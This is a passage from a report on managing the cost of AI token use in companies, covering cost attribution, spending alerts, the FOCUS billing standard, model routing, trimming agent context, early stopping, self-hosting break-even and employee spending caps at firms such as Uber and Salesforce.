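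A company that runs models on its own hardware gets no token invoice, but it still pays to produce the tokens. IDC (2026) recommends adding up the costs of computing, storage, networking, power, cooling and facilities, and expressing the total per million tokens for each workload. The result depends heavily on how busy the machines are. Servers that cost $60,000 a month and can process 100 billion tokens in that time cost 60 cents per million tokens at full capacity and $2.40 at a quarter of it. If the machines sit idle every night, comparing the 60-cent figure with a vendor's price would make the company's own hardware look cheaper than it is.

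The last step is to divide costs by results, and companies should count the results as carefully as the costs. If customers reopen 10% of the support agent's tickets, the agent resolved 45,000, at $1.56 each. Companies should also check whether an apparent saving comes only from missing labels. If a new feature of the support agent launches on a shared key and $6,000 of the agent's spending loses its label, the cost per ticket on labelled spending falls from 72 to 60 cents. Publishing the labelled share of the invoice beside the cost per ticket would reveal the problem.

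### Forecasting and setting alerts

A company that knows its cost per ticket can forecast its bill from the number of tickets it expects. The FinOps Foundation advises measuring each application for 30 to 60 days before setting a budget. It suggests, for example, a budget of 110% to 120% of that baseline, with alerts at 80% and 100% of the budget.

Those alerts can go off in normal months and still be slow to catch a real increase. The support agent's labelled spending is $36,000 a month, so a budget at 115% of that would be $41,400, and the first alert would come at $33,120. Normal spending reaches that level on day 28 of a 30-day month, so the alert would go off every month and people would soon ignore it. If the agent's spending doubled, the alert would come on day 14, after about $16,500 of extra spending. An alert that compares spending so far with the amount expected by that date would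 catch the doubling within a day or two.

Alerts also have to cover individual applications. If an application that normally spends $100 a day suddenly spends $1,000, the company's total for the day rises by only 27%, which could look like a busy day. Vendors' built-in limits are little help because they usually restrict tokens per minute, and an agent can stay below that limit and still spend a month's budget. The working group therefore recommends watching each application's tokens per minute as well as its daily spending, which often helps identify the cause of an increase.

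| What changes in the records | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Tokens per minute jump, but the number of users doesn't | An agent is stuck in a loop or keeps starting other agents |
| Each call costs more as a conversation goes on | The application keeps resending a growing history |
| Spending jumps, but tokens don't | Someone has switched to a more expensive model |
| The cached share of input falls while traffic stays level | A change to the opening text prevents the vendor from reusing it |
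| A public chatbot produces unusually long answers | Someone is abusing it |
| A key for testing starts spending heavily | An automatic test has no spending limit |

An alert is useful only if the person who receives it can act on it. IDC found that engineers typically notice unusual costs as they happen but lack authority over the budget. Finance departments have that authority but may not see the problem until an invoice arrives weeks later. IDC recommends naming one accountable owner for each AI workload before the company spends anything on it.

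Some evidence supports this advice. In the September 2026 State of Tokenomics survey, which the FinOps Foundation cites, organisations with a defined owner for AI costs and returns were 3.7 times as likely to show their chief financial officer the value of AI. Naming an owner may not be the cause, since well-run companies are more likely to name one and may also choose better uses for AI.

### A common format for AI bills

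Much of the matching would be easier if vendors described their charges the same way. The FinOps Foundation supports an open standard for this, the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS). It defines the columns in a billing file and what may go in them, so a company can combine bills from several vendors without converting each one.

Recent versions of FOCUS address some of the failures described above. Version 1.3 added information on how providers divide the costs of shared databases and similar services, and on whether a billing file is complete and up to date, according to APMdigest's *FinOps Foundation Launches FOCUS 1.3*. Version 1.4, which the standard's steering committee approved on 4 June 2026, connects usage records to invoice lines. As Alpay and Cowsert explain in *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* (2026), earlier versions could help a company see what it had used but not always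 what it was paying for on the invoice.

FOCUS 1.5 contains the main changes for AI. The committee scheduled its approval for 3 December 2026 and a public announcement for later that month. The FinOps Foundation's *What's coming in FOCUS 1.5, and what is not* describes new labels for the model and its developer, for input and output, and for tokens the vendor reads from or writes to its cache. Vendors will also be able to use their own credits as a unit alongside the cost in ordinary currency. New columns can identify the user or software account behind a charge and the key used.

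These labels would help a company tell whether its bill rose because it had more traffic or because the vendor could reuse less of its text. But the labels for models and tokens are only recommended, so a vendor can comply with the standard without including them. The working group didn't take up requests to mark reasoning text that vendors bill for but don't show, or to distinguish standard processing from cheaper batch processing. A separate price list, which would let companies estimate costs before running a workload, was still under review in October.

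The new columns identify who made a request but not who benefited from it. When one agent calls another, a bill would still list the shared research agent and not the sales team it was working for. Companies will need their own task numbers to link the charge to the team. They will also have to wait for vendors to adopt version 1.5, although several cloud providers already report token use in the FOCUS format.

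The Linux Foundation (2026), the parent of the FinOps Foundation, launched the Tokenomics Foundation on 4 August with 30 members. The new foundation plans to develop open standards for measuring the cost of AI and the return on it.

### How common tracking is

The highest figure comes from the FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026), in which 98% of respondents managed AI spending, up from 63% in 2025 and 31% in 2024. The question covered both what their teams managed then and what they planned to manage in the next 12 months, so the 98% may include some that had only plans. The survey drew on the FinOps community, so it probably included few companies with nobody in charge of technology costs, and 693 of its 1,192 respondents answered the AI section.

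An organization can manage AI spending without measuring it well. The same respondents had the most trouble seeing what AI cost, assigning that cost to business units and working out AI's value. The software feature they most wanted was detailed monitoring of AI spending.

EY used a somewhat stricter test in its spring poll, where 64% of senior US leaders at organisations investing in AI said their organisation actively monitored token use and had clear budget limits for it. The other 36% could include organisations that do only one of these. Even the 64% may not know what each deployment costs, since an organisation can monitor its total token use and cap its total budget without assigning either to particular tasks.

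The research firm Gartner found that 11% of organisations were completely unaware of what their unit had spent on AI in 2025, according to Fierce Network. Many of the others may have had only a rough idea, since the 11% covers only those that were completely unaware. Business leaders in Gartner's research put about 12% of their units' budgets into AI that year, and 85% planned to spend more in 2026.

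Budgeting is difficult even for companies that can see their costs. In May 2026, IDC asked more than 1,400 IT leaders what barriers they met when evaluating AI vendors' prices. The most common answer was the difficulty of budgeting for token-based pricing, ahead of unpredictable usage. This suggests that even a good forecast of how much employees will use AI isn't enough, because someone still has to convert it into tokens of several kinds, at several rates, for models that may change within months.

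Buyers seem to want better information more than discounts. In the State of Tokenomics survey, 23% of respondents asked vendors for more transparency and more detailed data, the most common request, while 4% asked for lower prices. That 4% may be low partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were already cutting their prices that month.

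## Choosing whether to redesign, move or stop a deployment

A company should keep a deployment running as long as one more completed task is worth more than it costs. That cost includes failed attempts and human checking, but not money the company has already spent and can't get back. If the task costs more than it is worth, the company should redesign the deployment if that could make the task worth its cost, and otherwise stop it.

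For example, the customer support agent that resolves 50,000 tickets a month costs $1.40 a ticket, with $1.00 going on tokens and 40 cents on checking. If an outside call centre would charge $1.20 to handle the same ticket, the agent costs 20 cents more per ticket, or $10,000 more a month. The $120,000 that the company spent on preparing its help articles shouldn't affect the decision, because the company can't get that money back whether it keeps the agent or stops it.

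Now suppose a $60,000 redesign would cut the token cost to 60 cents and the full cost to $1.00. It would save $20,000 a month compared with the present agent, so it seems to pay for itself in three months. But the company could save $10,000 a month just by stopping. Compared with that, the redesign gains only 20 cents a ticket and takes six months to pay off:

months to recover the cost = redesign cost / (tasks per month × (value per task − new cost per task))

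If the deployment were already profitable, the company would use the old cost per task in place of the value.

An average can also hide tasks worth keeping. Suppose a third of the requests behind the $1.20 average are complaints that would cost $3 each to handle elsewhere, and the rest are password resets that would cost 30 cents each. If the agent costs $1.40 per request, it saves $1.60 on every complaint and loses $1.10 on every reset. The company should take the agent off password resets, which would count as limiting an AI use in Cloudera's survey.

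### Routing tasks to cheaper models

Model routing sends each request to the cheapest model expected to handle it well enough. The software can pick a model before any work starts, or it can try a cheap model first, check the answer and send the request to a stronger model if the answer fails the check.

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.10 a task and succeeds 70% of the time, a check costs $0.05, and failures go to a model that costs $1.00:

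expected cost = $0.10 + $0.05 + (0.30 × $1.00) = $0.45

That is 55% less than sending everything to the strong model. If the cheap model succeeds with probability p, the expected cost is $0.15 + (1 − p) × $1.00, so trying it first saves money whenever p is above 15%. The threshold is low because the cheap attempt costs only 15 cents, and each success avoids a $1.00 call to the strong model.

This assumes that the check catches every failure. When it doesn't, the bill goes down, because fewer tasks reach the expensive model.

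| Share of the cheap model's failures that the check misses | Spending per task | Wrong answers delivered | Cost per task if each wrong answer does $10 of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.45 | 0% | $0.45 |
| One in three | $0.35 | 10% | $1.35 |
| All | $0.15 | 30% | $3.15 |

A company that looked only at its token spending would prefer the useless check in the last row. If the check misses one failure in three, routing is cheaper than always using the strong model only if a wrong answer costs less than $6.50. A check that is too strict does less harm. Rejecting one good answer in ten would raise the cost by 7 cents, to $0.52.

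Real checks can be very poor. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) reports a test on small open-weight models in which one check accepted any answer with a confidence score of 90 or more, and 80.56% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Another check, which compared answers with the source material, accepted only about a quarter of the answers, but none of those were wrong.

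Their main experiment went better. They gave 1,319 school maths problems to GPT-6 Luna, had Luna check its own answers in a separate call, and passed doubtful ones to the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. The combination got 97.95% right, against 97.88% for Sol alone, and was 2.19 times cheaper. Leaving out the cost of checking would have made it look 2.70 times cheaper. Sol got only 94.12% of the passed-on problems right, since these were harder than average, so a company shouldn't assume that its strong model will correctly answer every problem passed to it.

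When the same researchers trained software to choose a model from the question alone, it did no better than assigning questions at random at the same cost. The problems were easy for both models, so the results may not carry over to business tasks. But they suggest that checking a finished answer can work even when predicting a question's difficulty doesn't.

The rule about money already spent also applies within a routed task. Once the cheap model has failed, the company should ignore the 15 cents it spent and decide whether to spend another $1.00 on the strong model. If the task is worth $3 and the strong model has a 30% chance of solving it, the expected value of trying is 90 cents, which is less than the cost. The company would do better to give the task to a person or drop it.

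Average quality can also hide a serious problem. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that is right 99% of the time but fails every question about one kind of drug interaction. A company should send such questions straight to a model it has tested on them.

Vendors' tests often make the loss of quality look small. LiteLLM, which sells routing software, reports that its router saved 40.4% and kept 97.1% of the quality of Claude Opus 5. On the 220 test prompts, the pass rate fell from 94.5% to 91.8%, so failures rose by about half, from 5.5% to 8.2%. On a larger set of 8,399 queries, the router saved 74.5% but kept only 87.3% of the quality.

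### How much AT&T saved

AT&T, the US telecommunications company, is the best-known corporate example of model routing. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* reported in August that routing had cut the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks by as much as 56%, while quality fell by 2%. The figures came from The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*, which was based on an interview with AT&T vice president Mark Austin.

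AT&T's own account confirms that it uses a router to cut AI costs, but doesn't confirm the 56% saving. In *The Tokenomics Equation* (2026), Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, wrote that the router was reducing AI costs by "as much as 90%" and had already saved millions of dollars. He didn't say which tasks this covered or how AT&T measured quality. Both percentages are maximums, so savings on other tasks may have been much smaller. The 56% is best treated as an executive's estimate of a good result.

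Another of Austin's statements allows a rough check. He said in Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy* that AT&T's use had grown from about 8 billion tokens a day last year to more than 45 billion, while costs stayed relatively flat, so the average price it paid per token must have fallen by about 82%. Routing was only part of the reason, because vendors were cutting prices and AT&T was moving some uses entirely to open models. Open models' share of AT&T's AI use rose from 20% in May to 40%, according to The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*.

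Whether a 2% loss of quality matters depends on the task. If each task used to cost $1, AT&T would save $56 per 100 tasks. If the quality loss means two more failures in those 100 tasks, the change would lose money overall if each extra failure cost more than $28.

AT&T also looked for savings that don't need a router. Austin's team ranks its uses of AI by tokens and cost, then chooses a remedy for each. In AT&T's experience, open models trail the best closed ones by six to ten months, so the closed models it deployed over a year ago, which account for about 25% of its tokens, are candidates for replacement. Seven uses didn't need generative AI, mostly because they only sorted things into a few categories, which older machine-learning software can do without tokens.

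### Why routing saves less inside an agent's task

Austin warned that switching models in the middle of a long coding session loses the cached text, which costs a tenth as much to read as new input. In the last round of the earlier 50-round example, the agent rereads 106,000 cached tokens for about 3 cents. Switching to a model with a third of the list price, at $1 per million input tokens, would raise that to about 11 cents because the new model would have to process all those tokens without the cache.

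A cheaper model can avoid this by handling a small piece of the work separately, such as summarising one test log, and returning a short result. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, recalculated the cost of 600 published agent runs and found that delegating this way raised costs in half the settings tested. Most tool results were too short to be worth summarising, with medians between 118 and 286 tokens. Routing therefore works best between tasks or at the start of one.

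### Whether the best models are now cheap enough

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, disputes the idea that companies should save their strongest models for difficult work. Kharazian told IT Brew that "people are still buying the Ferrari" because it has become so cheap.

In the routing example, if the strong model's price fell from $1.00 to $0.40 a task and nothing else changed, routing would cost $0.27 a task and save $0.13 instead of $0.55. The cheap model would have to succeed on more than 37.5% of tasks for routing to save money, up from 15%. If the strong model's price fell to $0.20, using it for every task would be cheaper than routing, which would cost $0.21 a task.

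Smaller companies have even less to gain. At Ramp's median of $16.32 per employee a month, a company with 200 employees spends about $3,300 a month on AI. Cutting that by 40% would save about $1,300, which wouldn't pay for much of an engineer's time. AT&T uses 45 billion tokens a day, so it can spread the cost of building a router over far more work.

But what companies buy is weak evidence of what they need. Chris Talevi, security chief at the software company Domino Data Lab, told IT Brew that people often use the default model, and that vendors tend to make their best model the default. Some use Fable or Astra to write emails. Ramp itself bars frontier models from certain tasks that run overnight in a loop, such as compiling a daily news briefing. Kharazian's argument is strongest for varied work that staff do themselves, where a wrong answer wastes expensive time. For a simple task that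 runs thousands of times a night, routing or a cheaper default is still worth testing.

### Giving agents less to read

Because agents reread their record, removing text early in a task saves money in every later round. A method called AgentDiet uses a language model to shorten the record as the agent works. According to Kumar and Pandey, it cut input tokens by 39.9% to 59.7% and total costs by 21.1% to 35.9%. Costs fell less than token counts because much of the removed text would have been billed at the lower cached rate.

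In one of AgentDiet's tests, deleting old tool results worked almost as well as using the best language model. Deletion cut the cost to 65.5% of the original, with 58% of tasks solved, compared with 65.2% and 60% for the language model. A company can try deletion first and pay for a smarter method only if the extra solved tasks are worth it.

Tool descriptions are often easier to cut. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (Chen and Shi, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code sent about 29,000 tokens of tool descriptions with each request, and that leaving out irrelevant tools reduced this to 8,000. At the rates in the 50-round example, sending 21,000 fewer tokens per request would save about 39 cents a task. Shortening the files an agent reads saved only about 2% a round at first, but the savings accumulated to 22% of all input tokens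 after five turns.

Chen and Shi work for Paritok, which makes the software they tested, though they also report where it fails. When they removed the tool that let an agent recover original text, the agent searched for the missing passages itself, and the job took 46 turns and cost 3.2 times as much. Companies should therefore measure the cost of the whole task, because a shorter request can lead to a longer run. Kumar and Pandey also found that the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of tool results explained 4%.

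### Stopping an agent at the right time

Agents waste money when they keep working on a task that is hopeless or already finished. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) tested the code after every step of coding agents' runs. In its main tests, the median share of steps that came after the first correct fix ranged from 35% to 60% in successful runs. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and finished with a wrong answer.

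Late steps also have the most text to reread. If the 50-round agent had finished its work by round 32, the last 18 rounds would be 36% of its rounds but 56% of its input tokens. A company can't save all of these tokens, because the agents couldn't see the tests that showed their fixes were correct. They spent about half or more of the extra steps checking, and some checking is necessary. Limiting further rounds after the company's own tests pass would be a reasonable compromise.

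Hopeless tasks are harder to spot. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to stop coding agents' runs when they were likely to fail. The model saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens, at a setting that also stopped about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. For one of the agents, it saved 20.4%, while a simple limit on the number of steps saved 11.4%.

Those savings may not be worth the lost work. Suppose each run costs $1.63 and two-thirds succeed, about the rate for that agent. Over 100 runs, the monitor saves $33, or 20.4% of the cost, but stops about 3.3 runs that would have succeeded. Counting only token costs, the company loses money if a completed task is worth more than about $10. Early stopping therefore suits frequent, low-value tasks better than software repairs, which are usually worth far more.

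Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Continue or Restart?*. They studied 147,002 coding runs and found that the first 20,000 tokens barely helped predict which attempts at the same problem would succeed. Apparent early signs of failure mostly reflected how hard the problem was. In 216 of 224 combinations of budget and stopping threshold, letting the agent continue solved more problems at a lower average cost than restarting it.

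The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues' monitor could act later in a run, and restarting from nothing barely helped their agents either, raising the success rate from 66.6% to 66.8%. The rate rose to 71.8% when the new attempt could use the old one's code changes, but that test also used a looser monitor that stopped more runs. So a company that wants to restart agents should save their work first. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) argues that companies should judge a monitor by what happens after the alarm as well as by how well it predicts failure.

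An agent should stop and ask for help if it can't write to the file it must change or can't get software it needs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) lists both among the barriers that more attempts won't overcome, so there is no need to predict whether the agent will succeed.

### Accepting slower answers for a discount

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered half-price processing for requests that can wait up to 24 hours. This is useful for work such as summarising the day's customer calls, and it doesn't require changing models. If a quarter of the support agent's $50,000 token bill came from reports that nobody reads until morning, delaying them would save $6,250 a month, or 12.5 cents a ticket.

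It is a poor fit for agents, which need each answer before they can begin the next round. The cache can also expire during a long delay. Without caching, the 50-round task would cost about $4.60 at half price, down from $9.23, but it costs only $1.63 at full price with caching.

### Moving to other hardware

A company can also stop buying tokens and run an open-weight model on its own servers or on rented ones. Most of the costs stay the same however much it uses the model, so the move pays only above a certain volume:

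break-even tokens = fixed monthly cost / (price of bought tokens − running cost of own tokens)

Suppose a company's own machines have a fixed cost of $30,000 a month plus $0.10 per million tokens processed, while bought tokens cost $1.00 per million. The break-even is $30,000 / $0.90 = 33,333 million, or about 33 billion tokens a month. If migration adds $15,000 a month for the first year, the break-even rises to 50 billion for that year. Once the company has spent the migration money, 33 billion a month is enough to justify staying on its own machines.

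The machines must also be able to handle that volume. Spread evenly over a 30-day month, 33 billion tokens is about 12,900 a second, and 50 billion is 19,300. Suppose $30,000 a month pays for servers that can read 40,000 tokens a second or write 4,000. These speeds are invented, and a company should replace them with speeds measured on its own requests.

| Type of work | Output share of tokens | Monthly capacity, always busy | Monthly capacity, busy 40% of the time |
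|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that mostly reread text | 1% | 95 billion | 38 billion |
| Writing and chat | 25% | 32 billion | 13 billion |

The servers could not break even on writing and chat, even if they were never idle. With agents, they could pass 33 billion at 40% use, but not the 50 billion needed while the company is paying for migration.

Even that is too favourable, because vendors also charge less for text that agents send repeatedly. With caching, the 50-round agent's tokens cost about $0.55 per million, which raises the break-even without migration to 67 billion tokens. The servers would have to be busy 70% of the time to reach it, though that share could be lower if they also reused stored text. Falling prices are a further risk. If the vendor halved the original $1.00 price, the break-even would more than double, to 75 billion.

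Using an open model doesn't require running it oneself, because many vendors host open models and charge by the token. If one offered the same model for $0.30 per million tokens, the company could get most of the saving without buying or renting any servers, and running its own hardware would be cheaper only above 150 billion tokens a month.

AT&T uses 45 billion tokens a day, or about 1,350 billion a month, which is well above any of these thresholds. Few companies have that much work to keep their own machines busy. According to Mint's *Why AT&T Is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*, Markus said running open models in AT&T's own data centres reduces costs further, but expects the company to use a mix of its own hardware and the cloud.

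In Cloudera's June survey, 66% of respondents had moved at least some AI workloads out of public clouds. Such moves are therefore common, but the figure doesn't show that they saved money. Some companies may have moved for security or legal reasons. Many of the workloads may also have been running on rented cloud servers, so moving them didn't necessarily mean buying fewer tokens from a vendor.

In Cloudera's September survey, 58% of respondents said that moving a workload takes a moderate or major redesign, according to CBINEWS. The $15,000 a month in the example could easily be too low for them, since a new model may need new instructions, tests and security approval as well as new machines. The two results are compatible, because a company can find moving difficult and still have moved something. A company that has never moved a workload should start with a small one and record what the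 work costs.

### Pausing without losing the evidence

A full pause is right when a deployment is causing harm or running up costs that nobody can control. It also makes sense when each task loses money and no affordable redesign would help, but a price cut might. The support agent would break even at $1.20 a ticket if token prices fell by 20%, so the company could pause it, record that threshold and check prices again in three months. If the company scrapped the agent instead, it would have to pay to rebuild it later.

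When a company is unsure about an agent's costs or results, pausing it completely can make the decision harder. The company stops learning how often the agent succeeds, what each task costs and whether customers come back with the same problem. Employees find other ways to do the work, perhaps with AI tools that the company doesn't track. If the team redesigns the agent and restarts it months later, the model, its price and the mix of tickets may all have changed, so nobody can tell whether the redesign worked.

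Keeping a small part of the deployment running avoids most of this. The company could send a random 2% of tickets, or 1,000 a month, to the agent and the rest to the call centre. At a loss of 20 cents each, this would cost $200 a month instead of $10,000, if costs fall in proportion to volume. Half of these tickets could go to the old version and half to a redesigned one. About 350 tickets for each version would usually be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70%. The selection has to be random because the agent would look better than it is if staff gave it only easy tickets.

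If even a few wrong answers would be dangerous, the company can test a new version without showing customers its results. LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic* describes a tool that copies a sample of live requests to a router. A language model then compares the router's answers with the current model's, without being told which is which. The test runs for seven days by default and can have its own spending limit. Because it needs live requests, the company should run it before a full pause. The company should also save the agent's instructions, the model version, the call records and a set of past tasks with known results, and keep recording reopened tickets for several weeks after the agent stops.

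## Limiting what employees can spend on AI

A company can redesign a deployment because it chooses the model, the instructions and the number of rounds. It has less control over employees who start their own agents, as many programmers now do all day. Many companies therefore set spending caps, which limit what a person, team or application may spend on AI in a given period. By June 2026, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were all limiting staff use of AI or planning to, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Uber's cap is the best known. Its AI bill leveled off, but Uber made many other changes in the same months.

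### Uber's cap and its bill

Early in 2026, Uber encouraged employees to use AI tools, especially Claude Code, as much as possible and ranked software engineers on leaderboards by how much they used them, according to *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). By April, Uber had spent its AI budget for the whole year, and its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said he was going "back to the drawing board".

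In May, Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast that AI use was soaring but that it was "very hard to draw a line" between usage statistics and, say, 25% more useful features for customers. He added that the link might become clearer over the following quarters. Uber nevertheless said that month that it would hire more slowly than planned because of the benefits of using AI internally.

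Uber's cap became public in June. Every employee could spend up to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, Lung reported in *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget*. The limit covered only coding agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor. Because each tool had its own limit, an engineer who reached the cap in Claude Code could switch to Cursor. Employees could follow their spending on a dashboard and ask for permission to exceed the cap.

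On 5 August, Naga wrote on X that costs had fallen as more employees used AI, "not because we've restricted access, but because we've treated efficiency as an engineering problem". Three weeks later, an Uber engineer published the figures in the table below (Medisetty, 2026, *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*).

| Measure | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weekly users of AI agents | 7 times as many in August as in February |
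| Weekly agent requests | 9.4 times as many in August as in February |
| Total AI spending | Roughly stable since April |
| Cost per 1,000 requests, same model | Down almost 34% from its peak |
| Cost per session, same model | Down 52% from its June peak |

Axios covered the figures the same day under the headline *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026). The cost per request did fall, but the total bill had only stopped growing. The 52% drop is also less certain than it looks, because Uber's session data begin only in late May, and June may have been unusually expensive.

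When the cost per request falls 34%, the same bill covers about 52% more requests (1 / 0.66 = 1.52). Requests grew far more than that between February and August, though Medisetty doesn't say how much of the growth came after April. If requests doubled after April, Uber must also have saved money by moving work to cheaper models, and the same-model figures don't include that saving.

Many of Uber's savings came from new default settings. The most effective, according to Medisetty, was to run subagents (helpers that a main agent starts for small, well-defined jobs) on a cheaper model unless the engineer chooses otherwise. Uber also set the models' reasoning effort to medium, and its software now condenses an agent's record once it reaches 400,000 tokens. The session can then continue, although Mills describes this setting as a cap on the session. In sessions that engineers run themselves,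 Uber pays to store text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often leave these sessions idle for longer than five minutes.

Other changes reduced the amount of text agents process. Descriptions of more than 100 installed tools had added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to every request, so agents now look up a tool when they need it. Uber also lets an agent write a short script that queries a database and returns only a summary. This cut token use by 55% to 71% in four small test queries. In a fifth query, on a very wide table, token use fell from 1.4 million to 900 because the table no longer went through the model.

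By August, Uber had also changed the limit itself to one shared allowance for all the coding tools that engineers run themselves, which closed the gap between Claude Code and Cursor. Engineers get alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending, and a manager can approve a higher allowance. Medisetty presents this as a way to avoid strict caps.

It is unclear how much the cap contributed, because Uber introduced it in roughly the months when the bill levelled off and has not said how many employees reached it. If few did, Naga is right that engineering accounts for nearly all of the levelling off. The August figures don't settle Macdonald's doubt either. By then agents were producing more than 70% of proposed code changes, but that is another measure of activity. Medisetty writes that quality held steady or improved, but gives no company-wide figure.

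### Why a cap on individuals is not a budget

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees adopts Uber's original rule and approves two coding tools. The most its employees may spend in a year is

1,000 employees × 2 tools × $1,500 × 12 months = $36 million

Few companies would come near that. If 900 of the employees spend $100 a month each and the other 100 spend $2,900 each, the annual bill is $4.56 million. But the bill could grow almost eightfold without anyone breaking the rule, and approving a third tool would raise the permitted total by another $18 million.

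Dividing a budget equally among employees has the opposite problem. If the company can afford $6 million a year, each person gets $500 a month. The 900 light users still spend $100, and the 100 heavy users have to stop at $500. The company spends only $1.68 million a year, or 28% of its budget, while blocking most of the heavy users' intended work. It would do better to set a total, watch spending against it, and let individual limits add up to more than the total, since most people won't reach theirs.

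Willison (2026) similarly calculated a limit of $36,000 a year for one engineer using two tools, and took it as a hint of what the tools are worth to Uber. The figure is the most Uber would let that engineer spend without asking for permission. Uber's average spending per engineer could be far lower, and the value of the work could be higher or lower than either amount.

Dollar caps also loosen when prices fall. The 50-round agent task from earlier costs $1.61 on Opus 5.5 with caching, so a $1,500 monthly cap covers about 930 such tasks, or 44 per working day. If the vendor halved its rates, the same cap would cover 88 a day. A company that set its cap in June and left it unchanged was allowing much more work by October because of the autumn price cuts.

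### Setting limits by role, team or task

Salesforce sets its limits by role. In a November 2026 memo, chief operating officer Miguel Milano gave staff in sales, customer success, and professional services monthly token budgets, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026). Technical sales staff get $1,000, technical staff in the other two departments get $500, and non-technical staff get $100. Some employees had been spending thousands of dollars a month.

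A Salesforce spokesperson said the company has no companywide individual budgets and leaves the matter to team leaders. This is consistent with the memo, which applies the limits to every role in three departments but not to all Salesforce employees.

Role-based limits are easy to explain, and they let programmers use more tokens than salespeople, who need fewer. They work less well for people whose work doesn't match their job title, so the rules for exceptions matter. Salesforce's rules keep senior people out of small decisions. A second-line manager can approve spending up to 20% over the limit. Spending beyond that, up to three times the limit, needs a justification based on the expected return, and anything higher needs approval from the department head and the finance department.

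The savings can't be large compared with Salesforce's main AI bill. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in May that the company would spend about $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026, mostly for coding. That is $25 million a month, enough for 25,000 allowances of $1,000. Milano also told staff in the memo that even heavy users typically spend less than $100 a month, so the limits should affect only a few people.

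Other companies' limits vary widely. Business Insider reported the figures for Coinbase and JPMorgan, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised its reporting. Kay reported Tesla's in *Tesla Caps Employee AI Spend at $200 per Week After Adoption Push*. Huang and colleagues collected the figures for the aerospace manufacturer, Workday and Stripe in interviews.

| Company and staff covered | Limit | Monthly equivalent |
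|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, three departments | $100 to $1,000 a month by role | $100 to $1,000 |
| Large aerospace manufacturer | $250 a month | $250 |
| Tesla | $200 a week | About $870 |
| JPMorgan, some Claude Code users | $2,000 a month | $2,000 |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | About $2,000 |
| Uber, rule reported in June | $1,500 a month per coding tool | $3,000 with two tools |
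| Coinbase, by role and seniority | $500 to $5,000 a week | About $2,170 to $21,700 |

The highest limit is more than 200 times the lowest. Differences between jobs explain part of this, but companies doing similar engineering work also set different limits, probably because few of them know how much an extra dollar spent on tokens brings in.

Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company where more than 6,000 engineers use AI coding tools every day, sets AI budgets for teams. Swapna Bapat, who runs its business in India and neighbouring countries, told Financial Express that individual quotas risk "stifling the very innovation we're trying to unlock". A team budget lets one engineer use a lot in a busy week while colleagues use little. It also lets a manager who knows the work decide how to divide the budget.

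One faulty agent can use up a team's AI budget for everyone. Snowflake's *Per-User Quotas for AI* makes this argument, and adds that a team total shows that the team overspent but not who did it or why. Snowflake sells individual quotas, but the risk is real. In *The Pulse*, the founder of an infrastructure company told Gergely that one employee had spent about $10,000 in a week because of a caching mistake. A company can combine team and individual limits by giving the team a monthly budget and each person a daily limit high enough that only a runaway agent would reach it.

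Accenture is trying to limit AI use by type of task. An Accenture manager said in a leaked recording of an internal meeting that spending was becoming very unpredictable and its value hard to trace, according to Tom's Hardware. The company wanted to discourage unnecessary tasks while giving engineers plenty of tokens, ITPro reported. 404 Media, which obtained the recording, wrote that in many cases non-technical staff were using up tokens on unspecialised work. A cap on programmers alone would not limit that spending.

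Accenture also built software that routes work to a model according to how complex and important it is. The company estimates that 10% to 20% of business tasks need a top model or one close to it, and says that routing can reduce costs to about a sixth of the cost of using only top models (Fortune, 2026). These estimates are consistent only near the low end of the 10% to 20% range, because if 20% of tasks still went to a top model at average cost, those tasks alone would cost a fifth as much as using only top models.

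Limits by task come closest to what a company wants, which is to pay for work that is worth its cost, but people disagree about which work that is. Managers at the aerospace manufacturer told Huang and colleagues that bigger allowances would lead employees to automate things they shouldn't, such as writing emails. The analysts called this naive, because they expect automated email to make companies more productive. A large US airline avoids this disagreement by giving each project a budget based on the revenue it is expected to bring in. The budget covers tokens, travel and contractors, so the project's managers can decide whether an agent is worth more than a contractor.

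### Rankings that reward waste

In February, only months before its effort to discourage trivial use, Accenture told senior managers that promotion to leadership positions would require regular use of AI, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). This gave managers who wanted promotion good reason to use AI for tasks that didn't need it.

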